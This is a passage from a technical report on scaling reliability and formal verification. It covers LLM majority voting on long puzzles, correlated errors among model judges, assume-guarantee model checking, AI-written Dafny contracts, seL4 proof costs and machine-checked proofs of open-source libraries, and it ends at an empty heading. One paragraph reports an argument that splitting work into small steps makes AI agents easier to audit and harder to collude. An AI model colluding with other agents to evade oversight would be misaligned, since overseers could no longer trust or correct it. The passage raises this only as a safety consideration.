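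Voting can fail on some steps even when a model's average accuracy is high. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue checkers have to swap sides along a row with one empty cell. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy and each call made one move. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the model o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move. On Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard moves. Voting with k = 3 stopped being reliable beyond 11 checkers of each colour, or 143 moves, and more votes would not have helped. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong move 17 times in a row.

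The failures came from small copying errors. When copying a long row of identical red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help. If it does, the difficulty lies in the data format rather than the puzzle. Their test did not include MAKER's rule for discarding malformed answers, and they doubt that such a rule would catch errors the model is confident about. But it would probably catch these errors. A rule that every board must have n red checkers, n blue checkers and one empty cell would reject a board with a checker missing, just as MAKER rejected positions with a missing disk. The vote would then be among the remaining answers, and the right one might win.

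Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy is to look further ahead. Their system collects several answers for a single move and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks the model to predict eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, then ignores predictions that conflict with moves already made and holds a vote among the rest. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour in 76% of runs, using 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting. GPT-5.2 with 17 of each colour used 44 million, compared with 2 million.

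In most of the experiments, the number of first answers also grew faster than log-linearly with the number of moves, though slower than quadratically. A puzzle with n checkers of each colour has about n² moves, and the system collected n first answers for each move, so the total grew as about the 1.5th power of the number of moves.

Shared mistakes are common outside puzzles too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language models that judge other models' work. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean no connection. It was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%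 of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

Unanimous answers can also be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when all eight candidates agreed, the answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three sets of medical questions, and 79% of the time on a fourth, harder set. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it documents with counter-evidence overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Knowledge questions are a harder test than moving disks, where a model has all the information it needs. But the result suggests that once the votes agree, new information helps more than further votes.

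Meyerson and colleagues accept that correlated errors are an unsolved problem, and that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. They propose rewording the prompt between votes, adding noise to it, or using different models. Pushkin and Abbé's results support the last idea, since the hard moves were largely different for each model. Rewording is more doubtful, as *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that varying the input leaves the errors just as correlated and so does not raise the ceiling on majority voting.

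None of these remedies can supply information missing from the instructions. If nobody has told the candle shop's agent whether the basket's total should be in euros or cents, all ten votes may go to the wrong unit.

### Tasks that nobody has split in advance

The most obvious objection to the Hanoi result is that a few lines of ordinary code solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose Hanoi to test how many steps a model can carry out without error. Another objection is that most real work tolerates a few mistakes. They answer that some safety-critical work does not, and that requiring zero errors exposes rare failures that people would otherwise overlook.

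They also distinguish *execution*, which means following a plan, from *insight*, which means coming up with one. MAKER tests only execution. People supplied both the strategy and the split into moves, and each move had exactly one right answer. Some real work meets these conditions, such as applying a fixed set of rules to a form. Designing a shop doesn't, because two correct versions of the basket may not share a line of code. Exact matching would count them as different answers, so the system would need another model to decide which answers mean the same thing, and that model can also be wrong.

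In a first attempt to go further, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to divide a task, in this case multiplying two five- or six-digit numbers. One group of agents proposed ways to divide the problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other agents voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to a depth of five. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones, far more than a single call did. This shows that voting can also be used to plan a task. But multiplication is among the easiest tasks to divide, and any language model's training data probably contains the standard methods. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, where most of the team works, describes extending the approach to planning and generating ideas as the next step.

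In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious system from the company Lyzr. A planner divides business tasks, such as analysing contracts, into small actions. Several different models carry out each action, and the system groups their answers by meaning before counting the votes. By the paper's formula, five answers with an error rate of 5% each give a combined error rate of 0.11%. With up to 13 answers, the paper reports 3.4 errors per million, a 14,700-fold improvement.

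This figure equals 5% divided by 3.4 per million, so it may come more from the formula than from observation. Measuring such a low rate directly would mean checking at least several hundred thousand answers against known correct ones. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that when models are wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer. The studies of judges and legal questions contradict this. If all the models shared a misconception on one action in a thousand, no number of votes could bring the error rate below 1,000 per million. The system also needs each small action to have one objectively correct result, so it leaves out much of what makes business tasks hard to check.

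Splitting a task as finely as possible may not work best. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had agents work out the sales tax on 40 invented cross-border transactions. The work consisted of five decisions, which he gave to a single agent, to five narrow agents, or to one of two intermediate arrangements. The single agent was right 72% of the time, the five narrow agents 77%, and both intermediate arrangements 83%. The intermediate arrangements' lead over the narrow agents was smaller than the margin Santos had set in advance, so this is only a hint. It is more informative that the narrow agents' errors most often began at the last decision, which combines the results of all the others.

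Santos also planted a correctly formatted false record. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, most of all where the work was most finely split. A rule like MAKER's for malformed answers would not catch such a record, and neither would a vote at the next step, because every voter would start from the same false input.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps could also make AI safer. An agent that sees only one small step has little scope to cause harm and is easier for people to audit. Many separate agents would also find it harder to collude, and the steps can be done by less capable models. These are real advantages, but an agent that sees only one step can't notice that the plan as a whole is harmful or mistaken. Somebody still has to check the plan, and the formula for MAKER's cost does not include that work.

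It also leaves out the work of writing instructions. In Hanoi, a two-sentence strategy covers all 1,048,575 moves, and twenty numbers are enough to describe any position. In the candle shop, each of the twenty steps needs its own instructions, and the code that a step may depend on grows as the work goes on. If every call had to read everything built so far, the total reading would grow with the square of the number of steps, even without voting. To keep the calls short, someone has to write contracts between the parts.

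## Contracts between components: proving the whole from its parts

Since the 1980s, engineers who verify chips and communication protocols have checked the parts of a system separately, using exact contracts between the parts and software that checks every case. Splitting the check has greatly reduced the work on some systems and not reduced it at all on others.

### Why checking the whole is expensive

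A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. A state is a complete snapshot of the system. In the candle shop, it would include what is in the basket, whether a payment is under way, and how many candles are left. A system of k parts with s states each can have up to sᵏ joint states, so ten parts with ten states each can have up to ten billion. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*.

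*Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) gives an example from databases. In the two-phase commit protocol, a manager asks several computers whether they are ready to carry out a transaction, and tells them to go ahead only if all of them are. No computer may carry out a transaction that another cancels. To check this for nine computers, the model checker TLC explored 10.3 million states in just under ten minutes. With ten, it had checked more than 48 million after an hour and still hadn't finished.

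### The basic rule

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* avoids exploring the joint states. Let M₁ and M₂ be two parts, and let P be the requirement on the whole. Someone writes down an assumption A about how M₂ behaves. Two smaller checks then replace the large one: M₁ has to satisfy P in any surroundings that satisfy A, and M₂ has to satisfy A. If both checks pass, the two parts together satisfy P. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write the rule like this:

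1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The expression ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P. "True" stands for no assumption, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the system in which M₁ and M₂ run together.

Their example is a sender and a receiver. The sender takes an input, sends it on, waits for an acknowledgement and starts again. The receiver accepts what the sender sent, produces an output and acknowledges. The requirement P is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input.

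The sender alone can't ensure that inputs and outputs alternate, because it would take two inputs in a row if a receiver acknowledged without producing an output. The proof therefore uses an assumption, A, that there is exactly one output between a send and its acknowledgement and none at any other time. The first check shows that, under A, the sender's only possible order is input, send, output, acknowledgement, so inputs and outputs alternate. The second check shows that the receiver alone satisfies A, because it always produces one output after a send and then acknowledges. If an engineer later replaces the receiver, only the second check has to run again.

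People used to write such assumptions by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a learning algorithm to generate them and a model checker to test each one. In this example, the first assumption was that the receiver never produces any output, and it did not restrict acknowledgements. The model checker found a run that broke P: input, send, acknowledgement, input. The next assumption allowed an output after a send and ruled out an acknowledgement before that output, and both checks passed.

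The rule extends to longer chains, where each part relies on a contract with the next part and satisfies a contract with the previous one. Suppose a chain has ten parts, and each part and each contract has ten states. Each check combines one part with two contracts, which gives at most about 1,000 joint states. Ten checks cover about 10,000 states, instead of the ten billion joint states of the whole chain, and the total grows linearly with the number of parts.

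This saves work only if the contracts stay small. A suitable assumption always exists, because A can be a full description of M₂. But then the first check is as large as a check of the whole system.

### When two guarantees depend on each other

In the example, the receiver satisfies its contract whatever the sender does. But neighbouring parts often rely on each other, so that each one's guarantee holds only if the other's does. Reasoning from such guarantees can be sound, even though it looks circular. Suppose each part keeps its guarantee at every moment, as long as the other has kept its own at all *earlier* moments. Then neither part can be the first to break its guarantee, so both guarantees always hold.

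The argument needs a first moment at which something goes wrong. A guarantee that something will *eventually* happen never fails at a particular moment, because the thing might still happen later. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* (Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, 2015), by engineers at NVIDIA and two other companies, describes a chip design where this problem hid a serious fault.

In a simplified version of the design, one unit requests data and another responds. The responder sends data in two halves and also sends confirmations that it has stored something. Each unit keeps both kinds of message in a single two-place queue and handles them in order. In the faulty case, the first half of some data and a confirmation fill the requester's queue. The requester can't clear the data until the second half arrives, but that half is behind another confirmation in the responder's queue.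 The requester has no room for that confirmation, so both units wait forever.

The split check missed this deadlock. The engineers proved that the requester eventually accepts every confirmation, assuming that the responder eventually sends every second half. They also proved that the responder eventually sends every second half, assuming that the requester eventually accepts every confirmation. Both proofs are correct, but each assumes the other's conclusion, so together they don't show that either event ever happens. A check of both units together found the deadlock.

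Deadlines exposed the fault even when the components were checked separately. When the requester had to accept a confirmation within 8 clock cycles, its check passed only if the responder's deadline was at most 9 cycles, but the responder's check passed only if that deadline was at least 12. Agarwal and colleagues found the same conflict with other values, so no pair of deadlines let both checks pass.

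They also show how an error in one part can hide behind an assumption about another. A sender passes items to a buffer with eight places, and a counter in the contract tracks how many are inside. Suppose a faulty buffer sometimes reports removing an item when it is empty. The counter only holds numbers from 0 to 15, so it jumps from 0 to 15, which looks as if the sender has overfilled the buffer. But the check of the buffer assumes that the sender never does this, so some commercial tools discard the case as impossible and report that the buffer is correct.

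These are mistakes in using the method, and logicians have rules that avoid them. Agarwal and colleagues confirmed that the deadlocked design would not have passed under one of those rules, by Kenneth McMillan. But the user of McMillan's rule has to put the guarantees in a valid order, which the researchers say becomes a burden when there are many. So even when the contract for each part is correct, somebody has to check how the contracts depend on one another.

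### How much splitting saves in practice

The broadest test of the basic rule, reported in *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), gave discouraging results. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke took a set of systems with requirements on them and tried every way of dividing each system in two. Software generated the assumptions, and two model checkers, FLAVERS and LTSA, did the checking. The researchers then enlarged the systems by adding copies of the same parts. Splitting could handle larger systems than checking the whole in only a few cases, and even then the systems were only a few sizes larger.

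This test favoured splitting by making every possible division available, which an engineer would not normally have, but it also put splitting at a disadvantage by allowing only two pieces. In the same year, Păsăreanu and colleagues, who include Cobleigh, reported more favourably that splitting could be significantly more scalable, especially for well-structured systems with small interfaces. In one earlier case study, splitting outperformed checking the whole system by orders of magnitude after researchers had worked out by hand which few actions the assumption needed to include. The two results are compatible if most ways of dividing a system leave a large interface between the pieces.

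In *You Assume, We Guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) show that breaking a check into small pieces can take a lot of work. They wanted to prove that a simple processor that works on several instructions at once gives the same results as one that finishes each instruction before starting the next. They began with the part that produces the output. Its check failed because it could receive inputs that never occur in the real processor. So they added the part that supplies those inputs, then the parts that supply that one, and so on. By the time the check passed, it included the entire processor, so splitting had saved almost nothing.

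They then wrote three short descriptions of what certain parts do, without saying how. According to one, the processor's registers always hold the values that the simple version held two rounds earlier. When they used these descriptions in place of the parts, every check was smaller than the check of the whole.

The same approach worked on two harder cases where checking the whole had failed. One was a communication protocol with 110 bits of memory, which allow up to 2¹¹⁰ states. Henzinger and colleagues divided the proof into 13 pieces, the largest of which had 75 bits, so its maximum number of states was about 34 billion times smaller. The other was a method that processors use to run instructions out of order. The largest piece of that proof had 35 bits, compared with 67 for the whole. But people had to invent the descriptions, and Henzinger and colleagues called using such techniques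 on real problems "somewhat of a black art".

Dardik and colleagues automated the choice of pieces. Their tool divides a system into as many parts as it can and then regroups them in several ways. It starts with the parts that the requirement mentions and adds others one group at a time. It stops as soon as no error is possible, without looking at the remaining parts. Nobody has to write assumptions. The table compares TLC with a version of the tool in which people chose the grouping. Each ran on one processor thread with a ten-minute limit.

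| System | Whole: states and time | Split: states and time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit, 9 computers | 10.3 million, 9 min 41 s | 145,176, 19 s |
| Two-phase commit, 10 computers | not finished | 481,550, 1 min 8 s |
| Lock service, size 20 | not finished | 61, 1 s |
| Small consensus protocol | 70,903, 5 s | 65,543, 57 s |
| Firewall, size 5 | 56,072, 2 s | 56,072, 9 s |

For the lock service, the tool proved the requirement from the first of two groups of parts, so it didn't need to check the second. For the consensus protocol, splitting removed few states and took eleven times as long as checking without splitting.

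With four threads and automatic grouping, the tool finished 32 of 33 tests, compared with 24 for TLC. It was faster than TLC on 11 tests and slower on 14. One of its four strategies is to check the system without splitting it, and this strategy finished first on 12 of the 26 systems the tool could divide. Splitting worked best on systems with four or more parts, which may be one reason Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke saw so little benefit from dividing systems in two.

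Even with splitting, however, the number of states grew faster than linearly. Going from nine to ten computers in the two-phase commit protocol multiplied it by 3.3 with splitting and by at least 4.6 without. Two sizes are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that growth with splitting is still exponential, only slower. One of the pieces describes all the computers at once, so it grows with their number, whereas the contracts in the earlier calculation had a fixed size.

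### Lamport's objection

Leslie Lamport, who created the language that Dardik and colleagues' tool uses to describe systems, thinks proofs usually shouldn't be divided along the boundaries between components. In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* (1998), he accepts that people have to break large proofs into smaller ones. But mathematicians break up a proof wherever the argument allows it, and following component boundaries is just one, very restricted, way to do this. He argues that in most cases it creates extra work.

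Lamport's standard example is mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use the same resource at once. No process has this property by itself, and nobody designs such a system by building each process in isolation. Lamport instead looks for an *invariant*, a statement about the whole system that is true at the start and that every action keeps true. In the candle shop, an invariant could be that the candles in stock plus the candles sold equal the candles delivered. A checker then considers each action in turn. A sale moves one candle from stock to sold, a return moves it back, and a delivery adds the same number to both sides of the equation.

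Each of these checks is local because it looks at one action, but the statement it uses describes the whole shop. The longer that statement is, the more checking it takes. If an invariant has m clauses and the system has a actions, somebody may have to check every clause against every action, for m × a checks in total. If both numbers grow in proportion to the system's size, the number of checks grows quadratically.

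Lamport allows one exception. Extra work is acceptable if a computer does it, so splitting by component makes sense when each component is simple enough for a model checker. This exception covers more cases now that AI systems can write long proofs, but it doesn't remove the difficulty Henzinger and colleagues had in finding the right descriptions.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) combines the two approaches. It gives each component a contract and uses software to look for an invariant of that component alone. The local invariants combine to form an invariant of the whole system. Two case studies gave evidence that this was more efficient than looking for a single invariant directly. The candle equation, for example, connects the stock database with the sales records, so neither component can maintain it without a contract that specifies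 what the other does.

### Secrets that leak when two systems are joined

A whole system can violate some requirements even when every part fully satisfies them. The best-known examples concern secrecy. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough described two systems that each leak nothing on their own but reveal a secret when connected.

In a simplified version, each system sends and receives secret messages, and at the end it publicly reports whether the total is "odd" or "even". Each system also sends out a random number of secret messages. If system A reports "odd", an outsider learns nothing about whether anyone has sent A a secret message, because A's random messages could have made the total odd or even in either case.

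Now somebody connects the systems so that A's random messages go to B and B's go to A. Both systems count every message between them. If they exchange three messages and nobody else sends anything, both show "odd". If A also receives one secret message from elsewhere, A has counted four and shows "even", while B still shows "odd". The outsider sees two different words and knows that a secret message has arrived. Random messages hid the secret ones when each system ran alone, but they no longer do because both systems now count the same random messages.

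John McLean explained in the 1990s why the usual methods do not prevent this. The requirement that the basket's total is never wrong applies to each run of the system separately. Connecting two systems only rules out some of the runs that each could have alone, so if every run was correct before, the remaining ones still are. Secrecy instead requires that, whatever the outsider sees, another possible run looks the same from outside but contains a different secret. Connecting the systems can rule out that other run.

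The candle shop has this kind of requirement when no customer may learn about another's order. Engineers can still divide such a requirement if they choose a stricter one for each part. McCullough proposed a stronger form of secrecy that still holds when systems are connected, but some parts fail it even though they would be safe in the systems that use them.

### Contracts written by AI

The contract is the hard part to write in all of these cases, so it would help if AI could do it. Dafny is a programming language with contracts built in. For each function, the programmer states what the function requires from its caller and what it ensures in return, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets this contract. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models can write these contracts for functions that depend on one another.

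The DafnyCOMP benchmark has 400 programs of two to five functions. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain, each passing its result to the next. The other 100 have more complicated arrangements without loops. The test removes the contracts from a program that Dafny has already verified, and a model has to write them again. On the chains, the best model succeeded on 2% of programs within eight attempts, and most models stayed below 1%. On older benchmarks with single functions, models had passed the verifier more than 58% of the time.

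Xu and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists 13 models:

- OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini
- Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- DeepSeek: R1, V3 and V3.1
- Alibaba: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B and QwQ-32B

The models had little trouble with the language itself. In the preprint, about 96% of their output on the chains was well formed.

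The most common problem was a contract that left out something another function needed. The project website for *Local Success Does Not Compose* describes a function that adds up the digits of a number. A model wrote a contract for it that did not include the fact that the result is never negative. The code was correct and the contract was true, but the next function accepted only non-negative numbers. The verifier could not use a fact that was not in any contract, so the whole program failed verification. Such failures made up 39% of the 900 the team analysed.

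Part of the drop from 58% to 2% has simpler explanations. The programs contain 3.2 functions on average, so a model that got each function right 58% of the time, independently, would get about 17% of the programs right. The functions are also harder than those in older tests, because Xu and colleagues chose them from the most complex 30% of their source. A success rate of 29% on each function would give 2% for whole programs, even if connecting the functions added no difficulty. So the overall scores do not show how much of the failure comes from the connections.

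The way the team built the benchmark also suggests that models can do better with help. Claude 4 Sonnet translated the original Python programs into Dafny one fragment at a time. The verifier checked each fragment, and the model had up to ten rounds to repair the result. It produced verified programs in 564 of 1,200 attempts, or 47%. The task was easier in one way, because the model wrote the code and the contracts together and could choose contracts that were easy to prove. In early trials, the success rate fell from 47% for functions arranged in chains to less than 8% for arbitrary arrangements.

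Newer systems do much better on single functions. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% on DafnyBench, one of the older benchmarks. At that rate, a program of 3.2 functions would succeed about 78% of the time if the connections between functions added no difficulty, so a new run of DafnyCOMP could measure how much they add. ConVer, a system from May 2026 in which AI writes the contracts, succeeded on 82% to 96% of 45 C programs. These scores are not directly comparable with DafnyCOMP's because the programs and language differ, but they count against the claim on the DafnyCOMP website that the design of current language models prevents them from reasoning across functions.

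Most software has no formal contracts. Another study from May 2026 had a language model check code against contracts written in ordinary language. On one test set, splitting the check cut false alarms from 153 to 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised them from 63 to 137 for a smaller model. The weaker model may write contracts that are too strict and then report correct code for breaking them. Each contract can itself be wrong, so splitting helps only if the model writes contracts more reliably than it judges the whole program.

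All these methods also require the parts to be known before anyone writes the contracts. An agent on a long task often chooses its next steps only after seeing the results of earlier ones. A survey from August 2026 lists contracts between segments of an agent-generated plan as an unsolved problem. In the candle shop, the agent that finishes the basket in step 7 would have to write down everything the payment step may rely on, possibly before deciding that there will be a payment step.

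## The seL4 operating system kernel: proofs that grew with the square of the statement

Contracts keep the work of checking small when the parts of a system depend on one another in only a few ways, but the parts of an operating system kernel depend on one another in many. This kind of kernel, which is different from the kernel of a proof checker, is the innermost program on a computer. It controls when other programs run and which memory they may use. In 2009, a research group in Sydney published a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel meets its specification. The group also kept records of the work, which makes seL4 an unusually good source of data on how the effort of verifying software grows.

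### What the group proved

seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means that it contains only basic mechanisms, such as switching between programs, passing messages between them and controlling access to memory. File systems and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe the main result as functional correctness: whatever the C code does, the specification allows. It follows that no kernel operation runs forever, writes past the end of a buffer or executes code that an attacker has smuggled in. The group later proved that no program can change data, read data or take away resources without permission. It also extended the proof from the C code to the binary, the instructions that the processor actually runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

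seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. The first proof took about 20 person-years and came to more than 200,000 lines, and later additions have brought the total to over 600,000. Gernot Heiser, who worked on seL4, gives more exact figures for the first proof on his blog microkerneldude, in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). By his count, there were 8,500 lines of code, 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of handwritten proof. Only 11 of the 20 person-years went into seL4 itself, because the group also built libraries that other projects can reuse. Klein and colleagues put the cost at about five times that of ordinary good engineering for embedded systems, though below that of full high-assurance certification.

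Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, has flown with seL4 on its mission computer. Security testers had successfully attacked earlier versions of the project's vehicles. With seL4 installed, they could not reach the critical parts, even though they started with full control of a Linux system on the same computer. But the proof depends on assumptions, most of them about the hardware. The group's model of the processor left out caches, machine start-up and how long instructions take, so one program might still learn another's secret by timing an operation.

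### Layers, lemmas and invariants

The group divided the proof into four levels of detail. The top level is the abstract specification, which describes what each kernel operation does. The next is an executable specification with more of the design, followed by the C code and then the binary. For example, when the kernel chooses which program runs next, the abstract specification can allow any program that is ready, the executable specification can require the one with the highest priority, and the C code has to find that program in a list. For each pair of neighbouring levels, the group proved *refinement*, meaning that the upper level allows everything the lower level can do. Together, these proofs show that the abstract specification allows everything the binary can do.

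The layers saved a lot of work. Klein and colleagues found the security properties much easier to prove about the abstract specification than about the code. The refinement proofs then show that these properties also hold for the binary. Confidentiality needs extra care, because a lower level may rule out some of the alternative runs that hid a secret at the level above.

Proving such properties also makes the specification easier to trust. The seL4 specification is thousands of lines long, so a reader may well miss a mistake in it, and Klein and colleagues found that kernel operations with more code had proportionally longer specifications. The group proved short statements about the specification, such as "no program changes data without permission", which are easier to understand.

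Within each layer, the proof consists of many *lemmas*, small theorems that later proofs build on. Some of the lemmas that took the most work to prove concern invariants, which are statements about the whole system that every operation must keep true. In a kernel, one invariant might be that no two objects overlap in memory, and another that every entry in the list of waiting programs refers to a program that still exists.

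As in Lamport's method, every operation has to preserve every invariant, so 20 operations and 30 invariants would give 600 combinations to prove. Many are trivial, because the operation never touches the data that the invariant describes. But the group may discover only at operation 19 that it needs another invariant, and then it has to go back to the first 18. *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, a page by the seL4 group Trustworthy Systems, lists how much rework this causes as an open question.

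### Measuring statements and proofs

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured how the length of a proof depends on the size of the statement it proves. They studied 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total, from seL4 and the two largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection for the proof assistant Isabelle. They found a consistent quadratic relation within each project, so a statement twice as large needed roughly four times as many lines of proof.

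They measured a statement by counting the different definitions it depends on. In the candle shop, the statement "the basket's total is never negative" depends on the definitions of the basket and its total. The total is defined using prices and quantities, so these count too. Each definition counts only once, however often it occurs. They measured a proof by counting its lines, including the lines needed to prove the lemmas it builds on.

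For most of the projects, the relation was much weaker until the researchers adjusted this count. People often state a lemma in more detail than its proof needs. For instance, a lemma may be about red candles although its proof never uses the colour. The researchers therefore ignored definitions that never appear in the proof, and called the result the *idealised* size. For the lemmas about seL4's abstract invariants, a quadratic curve then accounted for about 94% of the variation in proof size.

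This adjustment makes the relation harder to use for prediction, because nobody knows exactly which definitions a proof will use until it is written. Klein and colleagues reply that an engineer could remove the obviously unrelated ones in advance. The adjustment may also make the relation look stronger than it is, because a longer proof mentions more definitions, so the adjustment ignores fewer of them. The 15,018 lemmas are also not independent evidence, because large lemmas build on smaller ones.

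The length of a proof matters because it is closely related to the effort of writing it. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared person-weeks with lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4, and found that effort rose linearly with length, both for projects and for individuals. Combined with the quadratic relation between statement size and proof length, this suggests that effort grows with the square of the specification. Matichuk's doctoral thesis, *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), presents this as a finding. Klein and colleagues, who include Matichuk, are more cautious. They point out that the studies measured different things, and that no one has yet shown that the number of definitions in a lemma corresponds to the length of a specification in lines.

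Heiser finds the quadratic relation intuitive. Whether code preserves an invariant depends on how much data can affect that code and how much other code can affect the data, and both tend to grow with the system.

He also warns against comparing proofs by the amount of code they cover, using the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. Its result should be in order and as long as the original list. But a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on meets both conditions, so the specification also needs to require that every number in the result comes from the original. The function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1, so the specification must also require each number to occur as often as it did in the original. Every added condition means more to prove, although the code stays the same.

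### Why ten parts can cost more than the whole

If the effort needed for a proof grows with the square of the statement's size, splitting the statement should save a lot of work. Suppose a statement of size 100 takes 10,000 arbitrary units of effort to prove. Ten independent parts of size 10 would then take 100 units each, or 1,000 in total.

Now suppose that each part's statement must also include 30 units of shared invariant. Each part then has size 40 and takes 1,600 units of work, so the ten parts take 16,000, more than the undivided whole. In this example, splitting saves work only if the shared invariant is smaller than about 22 units.

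What happens as the system gets larger depends on whether the invariant grows with it:

| Parts of size 10 | Undivided | Independent parts | Shared invariant stays at 30 | Shared invariant grows by 3 per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 98,000 |
| 40 | 160,000 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 676,000 |

With a fixed invariant, the work for the parts grows linearly with their number, and splitting already takes less work at 20 parts. If every new part adds to the invariant, the work eventually grows with the cube of the number of parts, so splitting ends up taking more work than not splitting.

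The last two columns probably overstate the work required. Parts that share an invariant can also share the lemmas about it, which people need to prove only once, but the calculation counts those lemmas again for every part.

According to Heiser's general formula, splitting a system into k equal, independent parts divides the effort of verifying it by k. He calls this vastly over-simplified, because the parts' specifications are together longer than the original, and someone must also prove that the parts work together. He doubts that splitting seL4 would make it much easier to verify. He says, half-jokingly, that a microkernel is what remains after its developers have removed all the easy parts. Almost everything in seL4 is connected to everything else, and a large part of the verification effort went into global invariants.

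### From lemmas to whole projects

The quadratic relation holds across lemmas within a project. It does not show that a program ten times as long needs a hundred times as much proof. To find that out, researchers would have to verify programs of very different sizes to the same standard. Heiser's figures for three systems, all verified with interactive proof assistants, are the closest available comparison (in thousands of lines):

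| System | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |

seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's. A quadratic relation would predict a proof 8.3 times as long, and the actual proof is 6.9 times as long. But CertiKOS has the shortest specification of the three, and its proof is four times as long as SeKVM's. Three systems verified by different teams can't settle the question.

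Even for single lemmas, the relation does not always hold. Klein and colleagues cite a later study of the whole Archive of Formal Proofs, in which it held for only about 50 of roughly 200 articles, although software verification was the best-represented field among those that fitted well. The steepness of the curve also varied widely between projects, so one project's curve can't be used to predict proof sizes in another. Mathematics has extreme exceptions, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but took centuries to prove.

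### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

People wrote the seL4 proofs, so long proofs took years of skilled work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The statements came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs open-source libraries on many generated inputs to see whether they crash, a method called *fuzzing*. Each test uses a *harness*, a small program that passes an input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a formal statement that, for every input, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker similar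 to Lean, checked them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests and all inputs under 64 megabytes, far more than fuzzing could try. Some of the proofs show more than the absence of crashes. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that some harnesses compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original. A proof that such a harness never fails also shows that no data gets lost.

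The work took a few weeks, according to Anthropic. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. At the pace of the first seL4 proof, roughly 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. That comparison exaggerates the gain, because proofs about individual machine instructions probably need more lines, and the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than functional correctness. The computing also costs money, and *Pre-QED* lists the cost of generating proofs among the things that must come down before verification can become routine.

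The project is weak evidence about how verification effort grows with the size of a program. The proofs for different libraries are separate and share no global invariant, so verifying twice as many similar libraries should take about twice the effort. This does not show how much effort a single program a hundred times as large would take. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove correct, so the programs it did prove correct may be the easier ones.

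### What people still had to specify and review

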